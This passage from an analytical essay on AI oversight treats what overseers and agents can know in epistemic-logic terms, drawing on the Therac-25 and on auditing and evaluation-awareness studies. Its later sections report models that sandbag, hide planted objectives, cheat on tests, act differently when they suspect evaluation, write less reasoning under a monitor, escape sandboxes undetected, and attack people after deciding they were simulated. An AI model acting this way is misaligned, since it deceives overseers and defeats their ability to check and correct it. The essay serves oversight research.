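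The final repairs, which the manufacturer set out in July 1987, included a sensor that showed operators the turntable's exact position, and error messages that people could understand. These changes added information to h's local state. Other repairs, including an independent circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, prevented bad runs. The older Therac-20 had the same editing fault, but its hardware kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the only symptom was blown fuses whenever new students practised on the machine.

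A hospital with a Therac-20 did not need an operator who could detect the fault. Leveson and Turner accordingly call the Therac-25's user interface "really a side issue". They blame poor software engineering, the removal of hardware safeguards, unrealistic risk assessments and a manufacturer that failed to follow up reports of injuries. Moses and Shamo explain why the operator could not catch the fault, a narrower question than why patients died. Hardware safeguards help only if they are independent of the software. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective thirty years after the accidents, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware safeguards still in use.

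### Checking a pilot's model against the machine

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann present a related method for studying aircraft automation in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). They describe the machine as a set of states with transitions between them, and group the states that the pilot does not need to tell apart for a given task. They also build a user model, a simpler set of states and transitions that represents what the pilot has learned from the manual and can follow on the display.

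A program then runs the machine and the user model side by side and looks for mismatches. The worst kind is when the user model places the machine in one group of states and it is actually in another. The program also looks for changes the machine can make that are missing from the user model, and for changes in the user model that the machine cannot make. In a case study of an airliner's autopilot, Degani and Heymann found that a pilot who changed the target altitude while the aircraft was levelling off could not always predict whether it would stop at the new one.

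This method would lead to the same conclusion about the Therac-25. After a fast edit, the user model would be in "ready with the new data" while the machine was ready with the old data. The method handles memory and prediction better than Moses and Shamo's, because the user model keeps track of past events and shows what should happen next. But a mismatch could come from a bad manual or a bad display. Moses and Shamo's theorem identifies the cases where the display is at fault and no manual would help. Heymann and Degani later addressed this problem too, with an algorithm that derives a suitable user model and display from the description of the machine.

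*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews the wider use of formal verification to find such failures. Both methods described here require someone to first supply a correct description of the machine.

### Would the analysis have found the fault in advance?

Moses and Shamo acknowledge that they chose a "cleanly bounded and thoroughly researched scenario" whose faults were already known. Their model contains a step in which the operator edits the data while the machine processes the old version. An analyst working from the intended design in 1982 would probably have left this step out. Run r′ would then not exist, and the behaviour would never be bad in the model's sense. The operator's knowledge would pass both tests, and the analyst would have approved the machine that later killed people.

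The manufacturer made this kind of mistake in its March 1983 safety analysis. It excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and it estimated a 4 in a billion probability that the computer would select the wrong mode. After the first Tyler accident, the company's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the fault.

A more suspicious analyst could have asked what on the screen would change if the machine failed to process an edit. Nothing would have changed, and the analyst could have found this out without knowing how such a failure might happen. This is probably the most useful thing the method could have contributed before the accidents. But an analyst who assumes that any internal step can fail will find many such gaps and has to decide which matter. Moses and Shamo themselves warn against adding a display element for every fact an operator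 needs to know.

Their repair is also limited by their definition of bad, which covers only unprocessed edits. In the Yakima accident of 1987, the software skipped its check of the turntable on every 256th pass through a loop, because a counter had returned to zero. The screen showed "beam ready" while the turntable was in a position not meant for any beam. A signal that tracked only edits would not have warned the operator.

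### From the Therac-25 to a learned agent

The Therac-25 model has two parties, a few states and no randomness, but the theorem does not require any of these restrictions. Its proof compares points with the same local state, whatever kind of system produced them, so the theorem also applies to an agent that runs on a neural network and chooses its words partly at random.

Suppose overseer h changes a report's recipient while the correspondence agent is working. The screen shows the new address, but the agent has already passed the old one to the program that sends mail. An engineer can make the change early in one test and late in another, and compare what h sees. If h sees the same screen in both tests but only one report goes to the right person, h's knowledge cannot be both sound and adequate. The engineer can show this without understanding the network.

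Showing that a display is good enough is much harder. The analyst has to check soundness at every point of every run and know at which points the behaviour is bad. Even for the Therac-25, whose software ran on a computer with very little memory, a US Food and Drug Administration official wrote in 1987 that the agency could not possibly find all the ways the machine might fail. Nobody has a complete list of states for a learned agent either, although a gateway can supply one for questions about which tools the agent has used.

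The model of the operator is also incomplete. Moses and Shamo assume that h notices and understands what is on the display and immediately draws every conclusion in the model. At one clinic, a therapist reported that the Therac-25 stopped about 40 times on some days because of apparent underdoses, so real operators had good reason to stop paying attention. The rules in D can also become outdated. An overseer may have learned, correctly, that the agent never sends a message marked "draft". If an update lets the agent send drafts it classifies as urgent, this rule becomes unsound, even though neither h nor the screen has changed.

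## Experiments on whether language models know what follows from what they know

Some oversight requirements concern the agent's knowledge as well as the overseer's. Suppose a company forbids its correspondence agent to send data to any business owned by Harlow Group, and the agent sends a customer list to Northgate, which Harlow owns. Let f mean "this message is forbidden". If the agent knew f, it disregarded a rule, and the company may have to retrain or withdraw it. If the agent did not know f, a list of Harlow's subsidiaries might be enough to prevent a repeat. To choose a remedy, overseer h has to know whether agent a knew f, which is written K_h K_a f ∨ K_h ¬K_a f.

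Rules about honesty also need K_a or something like it. The strictest version, "if the agent asserts φ, it knows φ", would make every honest mistake a breach, so a version that replaces knowledge with belief is usually better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, point out that deceiving people means knowingly misleading them. Tests for lying, such as the MASK benchmark, therefore assume that a model has beliefs that testers can compare with its statements.

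### Two meanings of "the agent knows"

Under the standard definition, the agent knows everything that follows from its local state, which consists of its weights and the text in its context window. If the context contains the rule about Harlow and an accurate record of who owns Northgate, the agent knows f even if it never connects the two documents. Closure under implication holds by definition, so no experiment could refute it. But under this definition, nearly every breach of a written rule would count as a knowing breach.

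People who investigate a breach usually mean knowledge that shows in what the agent says and does. For knowledge in this sense, closure may fail. To test it, an experimenter checks that the agent accepts p and accepts that p implies q, and then asks about q. (Strictly, such tests measure belief, because an agent can be wrong, for example about whether it is working in a simulation.)

How much of this testing is necessary depends on the definition of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five definitions from philosophy to language models. One, based on Crispin Sartwell's, requires a model to believe everything that follows from a statement and nothing that conflicts with it. No finite test could establish this, since every statement has infinitely many consequences. Another, based on J. L. Austin's, requires only the relevant consequences, and only with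 high probability. Many researchers had required less than either, counting a model as knowing a fact if it could complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is".

### Facts that models could state but not use

Early tests found large failures of closure. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction cannot retrieve it in the other. For example, a model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" could not name Bob's wife. "Bob's wife is Alice" is true at exactly the same worlds as the training sentence, so on the standard definition nobody can know one without the other. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that not every reversal is valid. If Kim's brother is Sam, Kim could be Sam's sister rather than his brother.

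Changes to training reduce the problem. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that altering a one-billion-parameter model's training data raised its success rate from near zero to 50 per cent. However, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained with other remedies and found signs that they store the two directions as separate entries. Such models answer correctly both ways, but they have probably learned two facts rather than inferred one from the other.

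Two-hop questions test closure more directly, because answering them requires combining two facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out any steps, the models could not combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

Newer models do much better with facts they learned in their original training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a set of tests from January 2026, includes questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro got 34 per cent of three-hop questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop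 questions. Closure in this sense is a matter of degree and weakens as steps are added.

Facts added later are harder for a model to use. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, November 2026) reports tests on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, the models could repeat a new fact 97 to 100 per cent of the time. They were right about 30 per cent of the time when a question required combining the new fact with an old one, compared with 51 to 54 per cent for similar questions about their original knowledge.

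Shi traces the failure to how fine-tuning stores the fact. Suppose the company fine-tunes its agent to learn that Harlow has bought Northgate. Asked who owns Northgate, the agent says "Harlow". But in the middle layers of the network, where the second step of the reasoning takes place, its representation of "Northgate's owner" still resembles that of the old owner. The agent may therefore send the customer list as if nothing had changed. When Shi replaced this representation with the one the model forms when it reads the new owner's name, the models answered many more questions correctly. A training method based on this finding raised accuracy to between 62 and 71 per cent. An overseer who updates an agent by fine-tuning should therefore test decisions that depend on the new fact, since asking for the fact itself reveals very little about whether the agent will use it.

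Putting the facts in the prompt does not always help if the model has to answer immediately. In a test described in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gives three people's birth years and says which other people were born in the same years, and the model must say when one of those others was born. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best models, which had eight billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50 per cent of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. These research models were far smaller than the ones companies use as agents.

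### Consistency when models can reason in writing

Agents can usually write out intermediate steps before they act, which makes combining facts much easier. But a long chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to contradict itself. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked models to write 300 formal proofs each. From each proof with a logical error, they took one faulty step and asked the same model, in a separate conversation, whether the step was valid. In one proof, GPT-5.2 had concluded A15 from "A16 or A15". When asked about this step alone, it correctly said that A15 does not follow and gave a counterexample.

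All nine leading models tested in this way rejected all of their own faulty steps. A model that always answered "invalid" would have scored the same, because every step in the test was faulty, but the counterexamples show that the models understood the errors. The number of affected proofs ranged from 58 for GPT-5.2 to 161 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou convert these counts into an "epistemic stability index", which runs from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2's proofs conflicted with its own judgements in 58 of 300 cases, or 19 per cent, and it scored 0.62. They interpret this score as a nearly 40 per cent chance of such a conflict, which overstates the problem because their formula deliberately magnifies low rates of inconsistency.

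The idea behind the index is useful for specifications. The idea is that anyone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France is committed to Paris being a city in France, and may not deny it. Closure then becomes a rule the agent should follow, and an overseer can check for violations by comparing the agent's statements with each other.

Stronger models have become available since that test. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) tested seven newer models on whether their probability estimates agree with one another. Suppose a model estimates that a news source is 70 per cent likely to be careful, and that a certain report is 90 per cent likely to be true if the source is careful and 40 per cent likely if it is careless. It should then give the report a 75 per cent chance of being true (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4). Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so that the model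 could not adjust one answer to fit another.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were more inconsistent on some questions, even after Potash reworded them. More reasoning did not explain the difference, since the two most consistent models wrote only 400 to 500 tokens per answer and some of the others wrote thousands. Within each model, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate, so an overseer could use inconsistency as a warning sign without knowing the correct answer. The comparison covers fewer than a hundred short problems, so it does not show that the best models stay consistent over hours of work.

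The form of the evidence can also affect how much weight a model gives it. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a probability of one half, but the next toss should change the first estimate much more. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models either a full record of 64 tosses or a summary of the totals, then showed them further tosses. A consistent reasoner would count either form as 64 observations. Depending on the model, the full record counted as 20 to 53 observations and the summary as 9 to 151, and larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the context, both forms counted as 58 to 67 observations.

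This matters for agents that replace old logs with summaries to save space. An overseer could ask an agent the same question before and after it summarises its log, get the same answer, and still find that new evidence affects the agent differently after the summary.

### Solving puzzles about knowledge

A model's skill at reasoning about knowledge is separate from whether its own knowledge is consistent with epistemic logic. A student can solve every exercise in a textbook on the subject and still fail to notice that two of their own beliefs conflict. Tests of reasoning about knowledge matter for oversight mainly when an agent has to work out what an overseer already knows.

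The muddy children puzzle is a poor test because models have probably seen it in training and a simple formula solves it. If the father says that at least one child is muddy, a child who sees k muddy foreheads can first answer in round k + 1, so a model that remembers this formula need not consider any possible worlds. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) created 1,400 puzzles that vary the story and who sees whom. In one new story, each of ten gymnasts receives a list of which others have reached a final. In half of the puzzles, each character sees only a random selection of the others, so the formula no longer works.

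Most of the models that Gabay and colleagues analysed did well on new stories in which every character could see all the others. Every model's accuracy fell sharply when the characters saw different subsets of the group. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on recognising familiar patterns than on tracking what each character knows. But the second kind of puzzle is also harder, so accuracy would drop somewhat even for a model that reasoned from first principles. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results may not hold for models from late 2026.

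Another skill is keeping a person's beliefs apart from the facts. Suppose h writes "I believe that Northgate is independent" and later asks the agent what h believed. The right answer is that h believed Northgate was independent, even though it was not. A team led by James Zou and Mirac Suzgun at Stanford (2025) tested 24 models on such questions with a benchmark called KaBLE. The newest models were more than 90 per cent reliable at judging whether a statement was true, according to a summary by Science Media Centre Spain, but they had trouble acknowledging a user's false belief. A follow-up, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (August 2026), found that the results depend on how the user expresses the belief, and that models have trouble partly because they check the fact when the question is only about the belief.

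Models can also know a rule about belief without applying it to themselves. It is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe it is", though both halves may be true. Zheng, Cao and colleagues found in *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026) that twelve models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, mostly recognised the absurdity. They also asked each model what it would say in various situations and, separately, what situation a speaker who said those things might be in. The two sets of answers did not match. The models' written reasoning suggests that they recalled the paradox as a known rule and did not work out what the speaker must believe.

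In the same experiment, the models chose to assert what they believed even when the evidence was against it. An agent like this could obey the rule "assert only what you believe" and still mislead h about what the records show. A company that relies on an agent's reports would also need a rule that ties assertions to evidence.

### Which state K_a describes

GPT-5.2 accepted a step while writing a proof and rejected the same step when asked about it directly. This is not a contradiction in the runs-and-points framework, because the two conversations have different contexts and so are different local states. But people who ask what "the model" knows usually assume that there is one answer for all its conversations.

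Smolin and Wilder tested a version of this assumption. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked the model 16 questions, some calling for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They checked whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions shifted when the same choice appeared as a bet.

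This is good evidence that capable models have something like stable beliefs about a single yes-or-no question. It does not test closure, since none of the 16 questions is about a further consequence of the belief. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs change as a model reasons. They had two weaker models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. Copies of one agent with the same weights and task can therefore end up with different beliefs.

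A specification can allow for this by defining knowledge relative to a context. Let K_{a,c} φ mean that the agent shows knowledge of φ in context c, which includes its instructions and everything it has read and written so far. The specification can also name a procedure, for example "ask three times in separate conversations, allow written reasoning, and count φ as known if all three answers are yes". This is close to algorithmic knowledge, with the model and the way of asking together serving as the algorithm. h can measure knowledge defined this way without assuming that a single set of beliefs lies behind all the answers.

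The main drawback is that conclusions no longer carry over from one context to another. If the agent knows in one conversation that Harlow owns Northgate, and knows in another that data must not go to Harlow's companies, we cannot infer whether it knows f in either. The company also has to specify which contexts count. To rely on the agent to refuse forbidden messages, h needs K_{a,c} f in every context c where the agent could send one. A successful test in one context shows only that the agent can recognise the rule in that context.

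After a breach, h wants to know what the agent knew in the context where it acted, but asking adds a question to that context. With a language model, h can restore a copy of the conversation from just before the agent sent the message and ask the question there, which is impossible with a human employee. But the question "Is this message forbidden?" may itself prompt the agent to make a connection it had not made when it acted. A yes is therefore evidence that the agent would have recognised the breach if asked, which is a weaker claim than that it knew.

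Asking the agent in advance how it would behave is even less informative. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they do, and finds the descriptions largely generic. Frontier models from three companies were better than earlier ones at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. Consistent answers across many contexts would not prove that an agent is honest, because an agent that has learned to predict its evaluator's opinion can be just as consistent.

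## Experiments on what overseers and auditors find out

K_h φ is an upper bound on what overseer h could work out from the available information. Experiments measure how much of this people and programs actually work out. Researchers need to know the truth to score the answers, so they often build it into the model themselves. In an auditing exercise, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Auditors with different kinds of access have different local states, so these exercises can show how much each kind of access helps.

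### Looking for a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the programs that rate answers in training, even by exploiting those programs' flaws, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective using the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and failed. With only four teams, luck or differences in skill could explain the result. But the result makes sense, because a model that hides its objective well may answer most messages as an ordinary model would, even though its training data look quite different.

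A later exercise was much harder for the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that sandbag, or conceal their true abilities during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some sandbagging and some harmless. The harmless ones could have odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors. The auditors, a blue team of the same size, then had to say which models were sandbagging.

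| Round | What the auditors could do | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, with simpler models | Read transcripts and try different prompts | 40 person-hours | Missed one of two sandbagging models |
| Final game, phase one | The same, and probe the models' activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Final game, phase two, same models | Train the models on up to 16 examples | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

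In phase one, the blue team flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbagging ones, so its beliefs were neither sound nor adequate. The probes correctly indicated deception in one model but also gave false alarms, and the auditors could not tell which readings to trust.

Training worked better, since a single correct example was enough to bring every sandbagging model up to its full ability, which exposed the one that the team had missed. However, the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore separate removing sandbagging from detecting it. After such training, h may have good reason to think that a model is no longer holding back, without knowing whether it ever was. That is enough to measure the model's abilities accurately, but not to decide whether to trust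 its developer.

One blue team and ten models are too few to establish a general detection rate. The red team was also trying to fool the auditors, so sandbagging that arises by accident may be easier to find. In an informal post in May 2026, Taylor gave the personal view that auditors can usually find a planted goal if the model is aware of having it, but that this may become harder as models improve.

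### When more access leads to fewer findings

Human auditors cannot repeat an exercise once they have learned the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor in *AuditBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they could run repeatedly. They trained 56 versions of one model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, then trained them further not to confess it. The auditor could write up to 25,000 tokens while investigating, then had to list ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

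With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, but in 14 of 16 when it could also use a second model trained to describe activations in words. The best tool overall had a helper model write many fragments of text for the audited model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58 per cent. When the auditor had to write the fragments itself, the technique did not help, partly because the auditor never tried it in two thirds of the runs.

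Other tools lowered the auditor's success rate. With one that altered the model's activations to make it more honest, the rate fell to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted effort on these false reports.

On the standard definition, extra access cannot reduce anyone's knowledge of a fact about the model. The auditor could still chat as before, and a new tool can only help to separate worlds that looked the same. The definition leaves out two things that mattered here:

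- Effort is limited. When Sheshadri and colleagues supplied summaries of earlier automated tests, auditors who read them questioned the model only about a third as often. They gained some observations and lost others.
- Evidence does not interpret itself. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. An interpretability tool picked out features related to programming contests, but the auditor went on asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

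Algorithmic knowledge better describes the programming case, because the auditor had a strong clue but its procedure did not derive the answer from it. A company that gives overseers another dashboard should therefore test whether they find more problems with it than without it.

The scoring rule is also more lenient than any definition of knowledge. An auditor who lists ten possibilities and has soundly ruled out all others knows that one of the ten is right, but not which one.

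Success also varied with the training. Averaged across the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. Overseers of a real agent do not know which group it resembles, if either. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that behaviours planted by narrow training are easier to find than those that emerge on their own. However, Haiku 4.5 is weaker than the models available as auditors in late 2026.

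### How much a warning signal is worth

Overseers of a deployed agent have less time than auditors, so they must choose which answers to check. The obvious way is to ask the model how confident it is. Mason and Anand tested this on four small models from different families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral), comparing the models' stated confidence with per-token entropy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words, and it is low when the model strongly favours one.

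They report the quality of each signal as an AUC (area under the curve). If h picks one sound answer and one fabrication at random, the AUC is the probability that the signal ranks the two correctly, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy had an AUC of 0.757. The models' stated confidence had an AUC of between 0.28 and 0.36, so they usually expressed more confidence in the fabrication. An overseer who knew this could reverse the signal and get an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72, but reversing it would fail with any model whose stated confidence was accurate.

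For the main experiment, Mason and Anand wrote 200 questions. Half had answers that the models could know, and half were about things like non-existent people and future events. A judge could check 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the answers and replace any fabrication it found with "the system cannot answer this". The table gives the percentage of correct responses afterwards.

| How the judge chose answers to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
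|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.8 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| By length, since fabrications tend to be longer | 79.2 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| By entropy | 81.7 | 86.7 | 90.2 |
| By entropy, with a separate lookup for citations | 81.1 | 87.7 | 91.8 |

Entropy outperformed length by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points, a modest gain, but recording it adds only about 2.4 per cent overhead to running the model. If every check fixed any error it found, checking a random 30 per cent of responses would have left about 83 per cent correct, so even using word count to choose which responses to check is useful.

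A signal of this quality should change h's estimate of how likely an answer is to be fabricated, but it usually doesn't settle whether the answer is fabricated. Suppose that 25 of 100 answers are fabrications, and that the entropy scores of sound and fabricated answers follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.757, a threshold halfway between the peaks of the curves would flag about 17 of the 25 fabrications and 23 of the 75 sound answers. The probability that an answer is fabricated would then rise from 25 to about 43 per cent if it is flagged, and fall to 13 per cent if it is not. In either case, h cannot rule out a world with the same reading in which the answer is sound, or one in which it is fabricated, so h does not know which it is.

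The AUC alone does not show whether a signal can ever give knowledge. Suppose a signal gives half of all fabrications a reading that no sound answer ever gets, and gives the other half the same distribution of readings as sound answers. Its AUC is 0.75, almost the same as that of entropy, yet h could identify half of the fabrications with certainty. Entropy does not seem to work like this. Mason and Anand found that the models often invented citations with low entropy and gave real ones with higher entropy. Honest refusals also have low entropy, like confident correct answers. No finite experiment could show that a particular reading never accompanies a sound answer. Entropy is better used to decide which citation h should look up, since finding the work in a reliable catalogue establishes that it exists.

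The figures come from a test set in which half the questions were unanswerable, and h would have to choose a new threshold for other work. The signal carried over to five more models, some much larger, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.88. But Mason and Anand note that providers of the newest models often publish only the text, in which case an overseer outside the company cannot calculate entropy.

### What people believe they have watched

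When people judge an agent's behaviour, they rate what they think it did. In a 2017 experiment by Dario Amodei and colleagues, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but seemed to be holding it, and people approved. A second camera would have let them tell the difference. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that models could also lead people with limited time or competence to overrate the answers and computer programs they were checking. More time or expertise might help these people, but a second view of the same program would not.

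Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to correct for such mistakes by modelling what the person believes. They describe behaviour by a list of features, such as "the hand grasps the ball". For each feature i, λᵢ is how strongly it is actually present, εᵢ is how strongly the person believes it is present, and Rᵢ is how much the person values it. Then:

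- The true value of the behaviour is the sum of λᵢRᵢ over all the features.
- The rating that the person gives is the sum of εᵢRᵢ.

Suppose grasping the ball is the only feature and is worth 1. If the robot's hand is only in front of the ball but the person believes the robot has grasped it, then λ = 0 and ε = 1, so the rating is 1 and the true value is 0. Ordinary training would reward the robot for holding its hand in front of the ball. A developer who knows that ε = 1 can conclude that the person values grasping, and can reward grasping instead.

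The correction can fail even if the developer knows exactly what the person believes. Suppose h rates the correspondence agent's reports and always believes that neat reports are accurate and untidy ones are not. h gives neat reports 10 and untidy ones 0. The developer learns that neatness and accuracy are worth 10 together, but not how much each is worth, and so cannot tell the value of a report that is neat but wrong. If h recognised one report as neat but wrong and gave it 2, the developer could infer that neatness is worth 2 and accuracy 8. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the available observations are varied enough to determine, by addition and scaling, every combination of features that can occur.

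This model does not require logical omniscience. A person can see every line of an attempted proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct, so ε can differ from λ even when nothing is hidden. But someone has to find out what ε is. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, and suggest using large AI models to build a broader model that includes the right one as a special case. Their work is theoretical, and a natural first experiment would be to show people recordings of an agent and ask what they think it did before asking for a rating. The results would need careful handling, because an agent trained on them could learn which mistakes people overlook.

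### Agents that suspect a test

A further difficulty is that an agent may behave differently because it is in an experiment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

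Considering it possible that this is a test, ¬K_a ¬test, is much weaker than knowing that it is one. An agent that had the same suspicion just as often in real use could not limit its good behaviour to tests. The better the agent can tell tests from real use, the less a clean test record helps h distinguish a world in which the agent behaves well everywhere from one in which it behaves well only when it suspects a test. Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers the extreme case, in which the test record gives h no help in telling these worlds apart.

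Models can distinguish tests from real use to some degree. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple probe of Llama-3.3-70B's activations could tell test prompts from real ones. According to 凤凰网, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. But a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72 and 11 per cent. Overseers therefore cannot rule out that a model suspected a test just because the transcript doesn't mention one.

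There is less evidence about how much the suspicion changes behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that they could complete by cheating, with or without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for the earlier Fable 5.1. An overseer who used only the labelled version would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate of cheating in the unlabelled one by a factor of about five. peralice calls this quick experiment very tentative. The unlabelled version was also a test, so neither figure measures how often Fable 5.2 cheats in real use.

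To look for the effect of evaluation awareness inside Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine audit transcripts and a judge score them. The judge found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. Without that information, h knows that the test results may be misleading but not in which direction to correct them.

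An agent can also mistake real people for part of a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during an AISI test. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So when the model reasons that its targets are simulated, h cannot take this as proof that it would have held back if it had thought they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation.

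Monitoring an agent can change what there is to observe. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. If the monitor relies on that reasoning, telling the agent about the monitor removes part of the monitor's local state. A monitor that reads only actions avoids this problem but has less information. AISI tested such a monitor on models trying to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards turned off but still refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. OpenAI reported in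 November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed a drop in the quality of a model's work.

### What to prove and what to measure

When auditors miss a planted behaviour, the result alone does not show whether they lacked the information to find it or failed to use it. A proof that the information is missing, like the one about the Therac-25's screen, applies to all current and future overseers. Failed audits cannot prove that the information is missing, however many there are, because the next team might succeed.

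Nobody could have predicted from proofs about information that an honesty tool would lower an auditor's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent, or that a skilled team would misclassify four of five models after 160 hours of work. Those results depend on how the auditors reason and spend their time. Experiments can also show that a model of oversight is wrong. An analyst would probably assume that adding a monitor leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. The proof would be valid under that assumption, but the assumption is false for agents that write less when watched.

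One study can use both methods. An experimenter could include a few pairs of runs that look identical on the screen but differ in whether the agent misbehaved. Overseers who report misbehaviour in those pairs are guessing, and how often they do so gives a baseline for the runs in which the screen contains the answer. If they do no better on those runs, the display already shows what they need, and the company should look at their training, workload and time. The experimenter still has to know which runs are bad, so the study measures only how well people detect the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to include.

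## What is observed of oversight in use

When people use agents for real work, nobody knows in advance which faults an overseer should find, as an experimenter who planted them would. The evidence therefore comes from researchers who watch overseers and from incidents that someone eventually noticed. It is patchier than experimental evidence, but it can test assumptions made before any formula is written, such as that somebody reads the log.

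### Scientists checking an agent's work

*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, published in July 2026 by the research institute Data & Society, reports fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists give coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks and judge whether the agents do them in a way that other scientists would accept. They run the agents under fixed conditions and examine the outputs and logs afterwards, without watching continuously. Because they are experts looking for mistakes, they are probably better placed than most overseers.

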